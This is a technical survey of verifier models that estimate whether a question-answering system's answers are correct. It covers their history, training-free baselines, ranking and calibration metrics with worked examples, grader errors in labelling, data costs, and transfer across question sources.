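# Verifier models that predict whether a question-answering system is correct, and how well they transfer to new domains

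## What a correctness verifier is and how it is scored

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Such systems sometimes return wrong answers that read just like right ones. A correctness verifier is a second model, added to address this problem, that estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. The system whose answers it scores is called the primary system. Researchers in different subfields also call the verifier a calibrator, a correctness model or an error detector.

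Building one takes graded answers. A developer runs the primary system on a batch of questions, labels each answer correct or wrong, and trains the verifier to predict the label from whatever is to hand: the question, the answer, the primary system's output probabilities, sometimes its internal activations. In use there are no labels. The verifier receives a new question together with the primary system's answer and returns an estimate of

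P(correct | question, answer).

The verifier's estimate applies to one particular primary system. If a small model gets a question wrong and a large one gets it right, the question has opposite labels for the two models.

Verifiers tend to do well on questions like the ones they learned from, but whether they work on other kinds is much less certain. Questions from the same source as the training questions are called in-distribution, and questions from any other source are called out-of-distribution. A verifier that learned from trivia is working out-of-distribution when it scores answers to arithmetic problems, and its transfer is how much of its performance it keeps on them.

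Some verifiers take only the question as input. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained language models to predict P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability that the model's sampled answer to a given question will be correct. The true value is the fraction of sampled answers that are right, so it is two thirds if 20 of 30 are right. A question-only score is available before the primary system starts to answer, which saves money when answers are long. The score can also mislead, as in an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 can pick integers at random and still be right about three times in four, so it gets a high P(IK) whether or not it can tell a composite number from a prime.

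### What verifiers are for

The simplest use of a verifier is to decide when the system should abstain. The system attaches a confidence c to its answer, the operator sets a threshold γ, and the user gets the answer only when c ≥ γ. This is called selective answering. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) extended it to test sets that mix familiar and unfamiliar questions.

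When a system abstains, the question can go to somebody else. Kamath (2020), in *Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering*, a master's thesis on the same work, gives the example of a model that reads medical reports to help with diagnosis and returns the case to the doctor when its confidence is low. Kamath also cites a study of pathologists whose diagnoses shifted towards the output of an automated assistant whether the assistant was right or wrong. This is a reason to withhold a doubtful answer rather than show it with a warning.

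The fallback can also be a stronger model. *ReDAct* (2026) uses uncertainty scores to decide when software agents should defer from a small model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, to a large one, such as Qwen3-235B. The operator saves little money if the score flags too many cases, because the large model then runs nearly every time, and errors still get through if it flags the wrong ones.

Verifiers can also be used to choose among candidate answers. The primary system proposes several answers to a question, and the operator returns the one with the highest score. The verifier must then distinguish between answers to the same question, whereas abstention compares answers to different questions. A verifier that has only learned which questions are hard may do fairly well at abstention but be useless for selection. P(IK) is the extreme case, because it gives every candidate answer to a question the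 same score.

### Tasks that resemble verification

Grading is the task most easily confused with verification. A grader decides whether an answer agrees with a known reference answer. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a language model grades each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or refused, and counts an answer that hedges between two candidates as incorrect. To check the grader, a human annotator labeled 150 answers for each type of question under the same guidelines. A verifier has no reference answer, because nobody has written one for the question a user has just typed. It learns from the grader's labels, including any mistaken ones. Since the same language model can fill either role with nearly the same prompt, readers of a paper have to check whether the prompt included the reference answer.

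Outlier detection is a related task that flags inputs unlike the training data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used one score, the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class, to find both misclassified examples and examples from a different source, but evaluated the two tasks separately. The tasks differ because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, question-answering models get a fair share of unfamiliar questions right. A system that abstained on every unfamiliar question would discard those correct answers.

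Predicting whether a system is correct differs from detecting unanswerable questions. The reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the accompanying passage does not answer, and a model has to recognise them. The right response to such a question is the same for every system and every person. A verifier has to predict whether a particular system would err, and systems also err on many answerable questions.

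Calibration is the closest of the four. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 0.7 are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that neural networks had become less well calibrated even as their error rates fell, and that temperature scaling was the simplest remedy and often the best. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes temperature scaling as rescaling a model's raw output scores by a single number, chosen on held-out data, without changing accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues found that the same temperature, 2.5, largely corrected a model on three different evaluations after training on human feedback had left it badly miscalibrated. But temperature scaling adjusts every confidence by the same rule, so it can't identify which confident answers are wrong,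 and that is mainly what people want a verifier to do.

### Where the idea came from

In 1957, Chow gave a character-recognition system a "rejection channel" so that it could refuse to classify ambiguous inputs. Kamath notes that Chow assumed the underlying probability distributions were fully known. In practice they never are, and most later methods learn the confidence from data.

Platt (1999) supplied the standard device. A support vector machine, a classifier popular at the time, puts out a raw score f with no meaning as a probability. Platt trained the classifier first and then fitted a second, tiny model on top of it. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, which repairs numerical faults in Platt's published procedure, write that second model as

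P(y = 1 | x) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B)),

where labelled examples determine the two constants A and B by maximum likelihood. The fit does not use bare ones and zeros as its targets. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative examples, the targets are (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), so that six positives and four negatives give 0.875 and 0.167. That keeps a small sample from pushing the curve towards certainty. From here it is a short step to a verifier: let y stand for "the answer was correct" and allow more inputs than one score.

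Researchers in question answering approached the problem separately, calling it answer validation. In 2002 Magnini, Negri and colleagues, in *Is It the Right Answer?*, tested whether web searches could be used to check an answer. They searched for pages where keywords from the question and the candidate answer occur close together, and compared the number of pages with the number expected by chance. For a question about which American river is known as Big Muddy, the candidate "Mississippi River" scored 55.5 on one such measure, and every wrong candidate scored below 1. The best version matched human judgments on 81% of 2,726 question-answer pairs, against 53% for a baseline that looked for the answer in the top ten retrieved documents.

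In 2006, the Spanish university UNED began running a regular competition, the *Answer Validation Exercise*. Entrants received a question, an answer from a real question-answering system and a supporting text. They accepted or rejected the answer and gave a confidence between 0 and 1, and their decisions were judged against human assessments of the same answers. UNED also published a training set of 2,804 Spanish pairs from earlier contests. These pairs were effectively graded answers, and only 24% were correct.

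IBM built Watson to play the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, in which contestants lose money for wrong answers, so it had to decide within seconds whether to press the buzzer. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown et al., 2010) describes more than 50 components that scored each candidate answer on matters such as dates, geography and the reliability of the source. A model trained on questions with known answers combined these scores to rank the candidates and estimate the probability that the best one was right, with separate versions for different classes of question. At the time of the paper, Watson attempted 70% of the clues and answered about 85% of those correctly.

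The same project had trouble transferring to new kinds of questions. In 2008, the unadapted system answered about 35% of questions correctly on TREC, a government-sponsored evaluation with more simply worded questions. Accuracy passed 60% after Ferrucci and colleagues added components tuned to TREC and retrained the ranking model on TREC questions. Because they report the combined effect of both changes, it is unclear how much the retraining contributed. The figures also measure the accuracy of the answers, not the quality of the system's confidence estimates. Still, the team evidently did not expect a ranking model trained on one kind of question to work well on another.

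### Scores that need no training

A verifier needs labels and training, but other methods produce a confidence score without either. These methods are the baselines a verifier has to beat.

The cheapest is the maximum-probability score, which papers abbreviate as MaxProb or MSP. It is simply the probability that the primary system gave to its own answer. When the system chooses among a fixed set of answers, such as the spans of a passage, the score is

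c = max f(y | x),

the largest probability that the model f assigns to any answer y for the input x. A language model that writes free text has no fixed set, and the usual substitute is the probability of the whole output, the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The substitute has a known weakness. There are many ways to write a correct answer, and as Kadavath and colleagues remark of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", the probability has to spread over all of them. A long answer can be correct and still have a tiny probability as a string. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found the score quite good for short answers from two language models and no better than chance, or slightly worse, on datasets with long outputs.

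Another approach is to ask the model itself whether an answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and take the probability it assigns to "(A)", which they call P(True). For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers with P(True) above one half were far more likely to be correct than answers overall. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Including twenty examples from the same task fixed much of this, so the better version of P(True) needs some labeled data. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, more for short answers than for code or worked mathematics.

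An operator can also estimate correctness without the true-or-false question, by sampling several answers and counting how often they agree. In one example from Kadavath and colleagues, a model is asked for the third president of the United States, and its five samples name Jefferson twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each. Jefferson is right, but agreement of only two in five suggests that the answer is unreliable. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning, so that different wordings of the same answer count as agreement, and then measures how evenly the samples are spread over the groups. It is now a common baseline, for instance in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026). Sampling methods require several runs of the primary system per question, and they cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

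### Scoring the ranking

Suppose a primary system has answered ten questions, six of them correctly, and a verifier has given the answers the scores below. The two right-hand columns show the results if the operator sets the threshold at that row's score and shows every answer with that score or higher.

| Score | Answer | Coverage | Accuracy of answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | correct | 10% | 100% |
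| 0.90 | correct | 20% | 100% |
| 0.85 | wrong | 30% | 67% |
| 0.80 | correct | 40% | 75% |
| 0.70 | correct | 50% | 80% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 60% | 67% |
| 0.55 | correct | 70% | 71% |
| 0.40 | wrong | 80% | 63% |
| 0.30 | correct | 90% | 67% |
| 0.20 | wrong | 100% | 60% |

The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six correct and four wrong answers form 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answers at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than all four wrong ones, those at 0.80 and 0.70 higher than three each, the one at 0.55 higher than two, and the one at 0.30 higher than one. The correct answer scores higher in 17 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

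AUROC weighs all parts of the ranking equally, but an operator who will show only the top half may want a narrower measure. The risk-coverage curve plots risk, the share of the system's answers that are wrong, against coverage, the share of questions it answers. For the example, these are the last two columns of the table, with accuracy converted to error. A common summary is the area under the curve, which is the average risk over all thresholds. Lower is better, and here it is 0.25. The area can be zero only if the primary system is always right, because full coverage includes every wrong answer. Kamath derives the minimum area for a primary system with error rate R. A perfect ranking has no risk until coverage reaches 1 − R, after which every added answer is wrong, so the area is R + (1 − R)·ln(1 − R). For R = 0.4 that is 0.09, but the example has only ten answers, so coverage increases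 in coarse steps and the minimum is 0.11.

Coverage at a target accuracy is the largest share of questions the system can answer while keeping accuracy at or above a set level. It is the easiest figure to explain to a customer. In the table, coverage at 80% accuracy is at most 50%. A perfect ranking of the same ten answers would raise coverage to 70%, with six right and one wrong. Ferrucci and colleagues reported Watson's progress in these terms, as precision at a given percentage of questions answered.

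However, coverage at 80% accuracy can depend on very few labels. If the grader had marked the answer with a score of 0.70 as wrong, coverage would fall from 50% to 20%, while AUROC would fall only from 0.71 to 0.68. Coverage also depends heavily on the primary system. If that system is right 85% of the time, coverage at 80% accuracy is 100% with any verifier, or with none.

The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, is an attempt to take the primary system's accuracy out of the comparison. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) sets out the steps. Sort the answers by score, remove the least trusted one at a time, record the average quality of those that remain, and take the area under the resulting curve. Do the same for an oracle that always removes the worst answers first, and for removal in random order, which on average leaves the quality unchanged. Then

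PRR = (area for the verifier − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random).

In the example, the three areas are 0.749 for the verifier, 0.600 for random removal and 0.887 for the oracle, so PRR is 0.52. A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, and 0 is chance. A negative value means that the verifier tends to score wrong answers higher than right ones. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), which used PRR for translation and speech recognition, calls such scores "perverse". PRR can also use degrees of quality, whereas AUROC needs each answer to be marked right or wrong. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) mentions this advantage for tasks such as summarisation.

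PRR scores from different papers are not always comparable, because some papers use only part of the curve. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* and *ReDAct* both stop at 50% rejection. The first paper's stated reason is that few real applications could discard more than half of their answers. For the ten answers above, stopping at 50% instead of using the whole curve lowers PRR from 0.52 to 0.31.

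### Scoring the probabilities

The measures described so far depend only on the order of the scores. An operator who wants to tell a user "this is 80% likely to be right", or to weigh the harm of an error against the burden of a referral, needs the scores to be accurate probabilities.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far the verifier's scores are from the share of answers that are correct. It sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. The ten answers here are only enough for two bins of five. The upper five have an average score of 0.84 and 80% are correct; the lower five average 0.41 and 40% are correct. The gaps are 0.04 and 0.01, so the ECE is 0.025, which is excellent. But ECE depends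 heavily on the number of bins. If each of the ten answers has its own bin, the ECE is 0.385, because the share correct in each bin can only be 0% or 100%. For this reason, an ECE from a small test set deserves some suspicion.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the verifier's score and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The example gives 0.21, while a verifier that always outputs 0.5 would get 0.25. The Brier score combines ranking and calibration, and it also depends on how hard the questions are. If the primary system is right only one time in ten, a verifier that outputs 0.1 for every answer would get 0.09 without distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues warn about their own Brier scores on a set of mathematics problems for this reason.

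Halving every score in the table doesn't change their order, so AUROC is still 0.71, PRR is still 0.52, and some threshold still gives 80% accuracy at 50% coverage. But the ECE, with the same two bins, rises from 0.025 to 0.29, and the Brier score rises to 0.29, which is worse than always predicting 0.5. A system with its threshold set at 0.70 would no longer answer any questions, because the highest score is now 0.475.

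A verifier can keep most of its ranking ability on a new kind of question while losing much of its calibration. Kadavath and colleagues trained a P(IK) model only on trivia and tested it on arithmetic, where it had an AUROC of 0.93 and a Brier score of 0.194. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC only a little, to 0.99, but lowered the Brier score to 0.042.

A Platt curve fitted to some graded answers from the new source can undo most of a uniform distortion. Distortions that affect only some questions are worse. Suppose the answers scored 0.95 and 0.90 come from an unfamiliar source on which the verifier's scores are half what they should be, and the other eight scores stay the same. These two answers, both correct, drop to 0.475 and 0.45, below two of the wrong ones, and AUROC for the ten falls to 13/24, or 0.54. Kamath and colleagues note that, in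 general, miscalibration on only some examples damages the ranking too. They add that ordinary recalibration does not help when the system cannot tell, at the time of answering, which source a question came from.

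## Collecting graded answers and paying for the training

Graded answers for a particular primary system rarely exist in advance, so whoever builds a verifier has to make them. This requires questions that have known answers and that the primary system has not trained on. A system is usually more accurate and more confident on its own training questions than on new ones, so a verifier that learned from them would tend to score answers to new questions too high. Kamath and colleagues held out some questions from their main dataset, SQuAD, when training the primary system and used them for the verifier.

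Developers usually cannot check what a commercial language model was trained on, so using textbook and examination questions risks testing it on material it has already seen. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats public source material as a possible source of contamination and gives more weight to benchmarks that experts wrote from scratch.

### Sampling answers and labeling them

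The procedure that requires the least computation collects one answer per question. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) does this with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. The grader marks the answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, which is called a hard label. Kadavath and colleagues instead sampled 30 answers per question from the model's own probabilities. The share of correct answers, which P(IK) is trained to predict, is a soft label.

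For a question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones, their training set held 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". If the verifier outputs p for the question, its total loss on the copies is

−20·ln p − 10·ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 20/30. The copies therefore have the same effect as one example with a target of two thirds. Thirty samples still leave some noise in the target, with a standard error of about 0.09 in this case.

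Soft labels are most useful when a system gets the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others, which happens often even with strong models. On 116 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol was right on 78.7% of attempts but solved 91.4% of the questions at least once in four tries, so at least one question in six had both right and wrong answers. For such a question, another attempt could easily have produced the opposite hard label.

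However, collecting 30 answers to one question costs about as much as collecting one answer to each of 30 questions, and training on many similar questions averages out much of the noise in hard labels. A soft label also applies to the question as a whole, so it suits a question-only verifier like P(IK). A verifier that also takes the answer as input needs a separate hard label for each of the 30 answers.

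AUROC requires two classes, so for evaluation Kadavath and colleagues converted their soft labels to hard ones, counting a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. Few questions in a set of grade-school math problems met that mark, so for that set they sometimes used a threshold of one quarter.

Correct and incorrect answers are often very unequal in number. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma-3-27B, one of its primary systems, was right on 78.8% of questions in MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. A verifier that called every answer correct would be 78.8% accurate. The developer can balance the training set by dropping some of the more common class or giving the less common one more weight, but this shifts the scores. After training on equal numbers, a score of 0.5 for this system corresponds to a probability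 of about 0.79 that the answer is correct. To correct the scores, the developer has to multiply the odds by 78.8/21.2 or fit a Platt curve to unbalanced held-out answers.

Weighting cannot make up for a class with almost no examples. Kapoor and colleagues tested one verifier on 62 programming problems, of which the primary system, LLaMA-2 7B, solved two (3.2%). The AUROC therefore depends entirely on how the verifier ranks those two answers relative to the other 60.

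Finally, the developer splits the data into training and test sets by question, so that all answers to a question are in the same set. Otherwise, the verifier can memorise that a question is hard, which inflates its test score. The same precaution applies when several primary systems answer the same questions. Xiao and colleagues pooled the answers of eight systems and used the same test questions for all of them. They used 70% of each dataset for training, 25% for testing and 5% for recalibration.

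### Graders and how they err

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is the same string as the reference, apart from details such as capital letters. This is adequate when answers have a fixed format. Kadavath and colleagues put ten worked examples in each trivia prompt, mainly to get answers in a format that string comparison could grade. A looser rule accepts any answer that contains the reference. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this rule still rejects "NYC" for "New York City" and that it accepts a rambling answer that names several candidates, including the right one. It would also accept "a bank run" when the reference is "run" in the sense of moving on foot.

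Token-overlap graders give partial credit. A common one, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Precision is the sequence's length divided by the answer's length, recall is the sequence's length divided by the reference's length, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is "Thomas Jefferson", the answer "The third president of the United States was Thomas Jefferson" has recall 1 and precision 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. The wrong answer "Thomas Edison" has an F1 of 0.50, so any cut-off that accepts the right answer also accepts the wrong one.

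An entailment grader is a model trained to judge whether one text supports another. AlignScore, a widely used example, outputs a continuous score, which Stacey and colleagues used as their main measure of correctness. A language-model judge receives the question, the reference and the answer, and returns a verdict. Kapoor and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore small differences in format but to mark a response wrong if it gives two different answers.

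They also compared three graders with human grading of one model's answers in five MMLU subjects. The accuracy implied by substring matching differed from the human figure by 16.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-3.5 and 4.5 for GPT-4. The gaps varied widely by subject, with GPT-3.5 further off than substring matching in anatomy and mathematics, and GPT-4 off by 14.5 points in philosophy. The comparison is also a lenient test of graders for verifier training, because it measures only total accuracy. A grader that wrongly passed ten answers and wrongly failed ten others would show no gap, but the verifier would be trained on twenty wrong labels.

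Comparing graders with people answer by answer is a better test. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven graders with human labels on 450 answers, each labelled by four people. The language-model judge and AlignScore agreed best with the human labels. The results of overlap graders depended heavily on the cut-off, and the best cut-off differed between datasets.

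The same study found a bias linked to length. As an answer gets longer, its ROUGE-L F1 falls, even if the extra words are harmless, and so does the probability of the whole answer. Long answers therefore tend to get both low grades and low confidence scores, whether or not they are correct. When Santilli and colleagues used answer length alone as a confidence score, it was competitive with real methods under overlap graders but came last under language-model judges.

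A trained verifier is probably more exposed to this than an untrained score, because it is trained to reproduce the grader's judgments. On long answers to biomedical questions, Stacey and colleagues found that a probe trained on AlignScore labels had a PRR of 0.39 when AlignScore also graded the test. A probe trained on a language-model judge's labels scored −0.08 on the same test, even though its training questions came from the same source. The choice of training grader also affects transfer. Santilli and colleagues warn that a language model used both as the judge and as part of the confidence method may make the same errors in both roles, which would make the method look better than it is. They advise checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

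Mathematical answers pose their own grading problem because one quantity can be written correctly in many forms. Ansari and colleagues report a case in which a rule-based grader awarded zero to GPT-5.6-Sol for giving the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer, √6·P/18. Physicists on the project audited 308 apparent errors across six physics benchmarks and attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference solutions, 95 to graders and only 19 to the model. Most of the grader errors came from two benchmarks with rule-based graders. The audited cases weren't a random sample, and on four of the benchmarks the physicists looked only at questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt. The counts therefore don't give an error rate for all labels, and they don't cover wrong answers that a grader passed.

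### How label errors hide a verifier's quality

Suppose that a share a of the answers labeled correct are really wrong, and a share b of those labeled wrong are really right. Suppose also that, among answers that are truly right and among those that are truly wrong, the mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's score. Santilli and colleagues derive the measured AUROC by taking pairs of one answer labeled correct and one labeled wrong, and splitting them according to the truth. Writing A for the true AUROC, the four cases are:

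| Truth about the pair | Share of pairs | Share if a = 0.05, b = 0.20 | Chance that the answer labeled correct scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels are right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.76 | A |
| Both labels are wrong | ab | 0.01 | 1 − A |
| Both answers are right | (1 − a)b | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Both answers are wrong | a(1 − b) | 0.04 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the shares by the chances and adding up gives

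measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − a − b).

With the error shares in the table, a verifier whose true AUROC is 0.85 appears to have an AUROC of 0.76, and a perfect verifier would appear to have 0.875.

This kind of error shrinks every verifier's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor. As long as a + b is below 1, the better of two verifiers still scores higher on a large enough test set. Verifiers can also still be trained to rank answers well, since *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) shows that one can optimise AUROC without knowing the error rates. Calibration suffers more, because the verifier learns how often the grader marks answers correct rather than how often they are correct, and a calibration test that uses the same grader cannot reveal the difference.

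A developer can make a rough correction by checking a small sample of answers by hand. If they check 100 answers of each label and find 5 and 20 mistakes, they can estimate the true distance from 0.5 by dividing the measured distance by 0.75. With samples of that size, the estimate of b has a standard error of 0.04.

The correction fails when the grader's mistakes are correlated with the verifier's score. If the grader tends to pass wrong answers that the verifier scores highly, or to fail right answers that it scores low, the measured AUROC is too high. The opposite mistakes make it too low. Answer length is one cause of this correlation, and Santilli and colleagues suggest unusual vocabulary as another, because rare words can both lower a model's confidence and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. The size of the error differs between verifiers, so they can be ranked in the wrong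 order.

### When the primary system outdoes its graders

Reference answers come from people, and the best primary systems now correct some of them. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists and tested AI agents on them. Instead of using a language-model judge, which they saw as an extra source of error, they rewrote the problems to have numerical answers. They still marked several right answers wrong at first. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with the agent, GPT-6 Astra, whose final score was 49 out of 50. A verifier trained on the first set of labels would have learned to distrust right answers on problems where the agent had done better than the specialists.

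Errors in the reference answers distort a verifier's measured AUROC more as the primary system improves. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong, regardless of question difficulty, and no wrong answer matches a wrong reference. If the primary system is right 60% of the time, about 4% of the answers labeled wrong are actually right, and a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.83. If the system is right 95% of the time, that share rises to 36%, and the same verifier's AUROC is measured as 0.72. Someone who upgraded the primary system might wrongly conclude that the verifier had become worse. Comparing an easy question source with a hard one can likewise suggest a failure of transfer where there is none.

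Repeated failure on a question is a useful sign of a bad label. In the four benchmarks where Ansari and colleagues audited only questions on which every attempt had been rejected, the physicists blamed the model in 12 of 250 cases. A developer with a strong primary system can therefore start a manual check with the questions the system always seems to get wrong. But checking only these lowers b without changing a, so the developer also needs to check some of the answers labeled correct.

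### Data and compute

Published verifiers have needed a few thousand to tens of thousands of graded answers:

| Source | Part that was trained | Graded answers for training | Training effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | Random forest with seven inputs | 3,200, half of them from a second dataset | Fast to train |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Adapters in a language model with 7 or 13 billion parameters | About 20,000 | 1 to 3 GPU-days, on four GPUs |
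| Xiao and colleagues | Adapters in a language model with 8 billion parameters | About 10,000 per dataset | One pass through the data |
| Stacey and colleagues | Probes on a model's internal activations | 1,800 | Over 10,000 GPU-hours for more than 2,000 probes |

Adapters are small sets of extra weights that the developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged, which reduces the computation needed. The training time that Kapoor and colleagues report could mean either 6 to 18 hours with four GPUs running together or one to three full days. Their settings amount to about 16 passes through 20,000 examples, so Xiao and colleagues, who made a single pass, trained far less. The total for Stacey and colleagues averages about five GPU-hours per probe, but it covers a research project that compared many designs. A developer who has already chosen a design needs to train only one probe.

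The figures don't establish a minimum number of graded examples. Kapoor and colleagues say that 1,000 are sufficient, meaning enough to beat untrained baselines. Both ranking and calibration kept improving with more data, though more slowly after about 5,000 examples. Stacey and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they doubled or quadrupled their 1,800 examples, but did not repeat every experiment at the larger sizes.

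For difficult questions, the labels are likely to cost more than the training. GPT-6 Astra's answers to the 50 physics problems cost $116, or $2.33 each, so 1,000 answers at that price would cost about $2,300. Sampling 30 answers per question to produce soft labels would raise that to about $70,000. But 1,000 reference solutions could also take up to 1,000 days of expert work, since Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical problem takes a world expert up to a day without AI. Experts can also be hard to find. Ansari and colleagues could audit only 56 of the 70 problems in one benchmark because they lacked specialists in the remaining fields.

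### When the primary system changes

Replacing the primary system makes the old labels unreliable, even if the new system is no more accurate. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design trained on different text. On one trivia test, the first model got 650 questions right that the second got wrong, and the second got 826 right that the first got wrong.

Labels can change even when the model's weights don't. In the physics tests by Chandra and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of 50 problems both with and without web search, but the two sets of solved problems differed. With search, it copied starting values from a related paper instead of using those in the question, a mistake it did not make offline. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain some of the difference. Still, a developer who changes the tools, the prompt or the sampling settings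 should assume that some labels have changed.

When the primary system changes, the developer can reuse the questions and reference answers but has to collect new answers, grade them, and check a sample of the grades by hand again, because the shares a and b depend on how accurate the primary system is. A probe needs retraining whenever the underlying model changes, since the new model's internal activations may not encode information in the same way. A verifier that takes only text as input can run on the new system's answers without retraining, and Kapoor and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both had some success with this. The developer should still test it on newly graded answers before relying on its probabilities or its old threshold.

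## Verifiers built on confidence scores and surface features

The kind of verifier that needs the least compute is a small classifier that uses a few numbers as input instead of the text of the question. Some are numbers the primary system already produces, such as the probabilities of its top few answers, and others are simple measurements such as the length of the passage. Most experiments on this design date from 2020 to 2022 and used primary systems that were tiny by current standards, so their accuracy figures are out of date. The reasons the design helped on some test sets and not on others depend less on the size of the model.

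### Seven inputs and a random forest

Kamath and colleagues used BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, as their primary system. They trained it on SQuAD, a large set of questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Given a question and a passage, the system assigns a probability to every span of words in the passage and returns the most probable one. They graded its answers by exact match.

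Their verifier is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. Its seven inputs are the five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. Logistic regression and a small neural network did slightly worse on the same inputs.

Five other datasets in the same format supplied unfamiliar questions. NewsQA uses news articles, TriviaQA and SearchQA pair trivia questions with snippets from the web, Natural Questions consists of real search queries, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts. BERT correctly answered 81% of the questions in SQuAD, 40% to 48% in four of the other datasets, and 18% in SearchQA.

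Each experiment trained the verifier on SQuAD and one of the five datasets, then tested it on SQuAD and a different one of the five, for a total of 20 pairings. Each test set had 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from the new source, to imitate a service whose users ask some questions the developer prepared for and some that nobody foresaw. The results below are averages over the 20 pairings of the area under the risk-coverage curve, in percent (lower is better).

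| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Area under risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 48.2% | 21.1% | 20.54 |
| Maximum probability, after adding the extra dataset to the primary system's training | 51.8% | 22.8% | 19.61 |
| Verifier trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% | 19.27 |
| Verifier trained on SQuAD and the extra dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% | 18.47 |
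| Perfect ranking of the original system's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% | 9.64 |

The verifier trained with the extra dataset did best, gaining 7.8 points of coverage at 80% accuracy. Kamath and colleagues stress that the extra examples were more useful for training the verifier than for retraining the primary system. But the verifier trained only on SQuAD gained 5.4 points without any unfamiliar questions in its training data. Even the better verifier closed only about a fifth of the gap in area between the maximum-probability score and a perfect ranking.

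An untrained score based on dropout matched the verifier. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and a developer can also leave it on when the system answers questions. Kamath and colleagues ran BERT this way 30 times per question and averaged the probability of the chosen answer. This gave 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy without any graded answers. Feeding the dropout results to the verifier raised coverage to 60.0%. However, the method requires 30 runs per question and access to the model's internals.

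### Why the maximum-probability score fails on mixtures

When BERT gave an answer a probability of about 0.6, the answer was right roughly 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on the other datasets. A single threshold treats the two groups alike. If they were equally common, 62.5% of the answers with a score of 0.6 would be right. An operator who needs 80% accuracy has to raise the threshold, which also discards SQuAD answers that were accurate enough to show.

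BERT's probabilities were too low on SQuAD questions because the dataset gives one reference answer per question for training but accepts several in testing. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one in testing too, the probabilities were well calibrated on SQuAD but still too high on all the other datasets.

The verifier corrected some of this. At 80% accuracy, SQuAD questions made up 62% of those answered under the maximum-probability score and 68% of those answered under the verifier. Given the coverage figures, this means the verifier raised the share of SQuAD questions answered from about 59% to 76%, while the share of unfamiliar questions answered stayed almost the same, at 37% and 36%. The entire gain in coverage therefore came from SQuAD questions that the maximum-probability score's stricter threshold had rejected.

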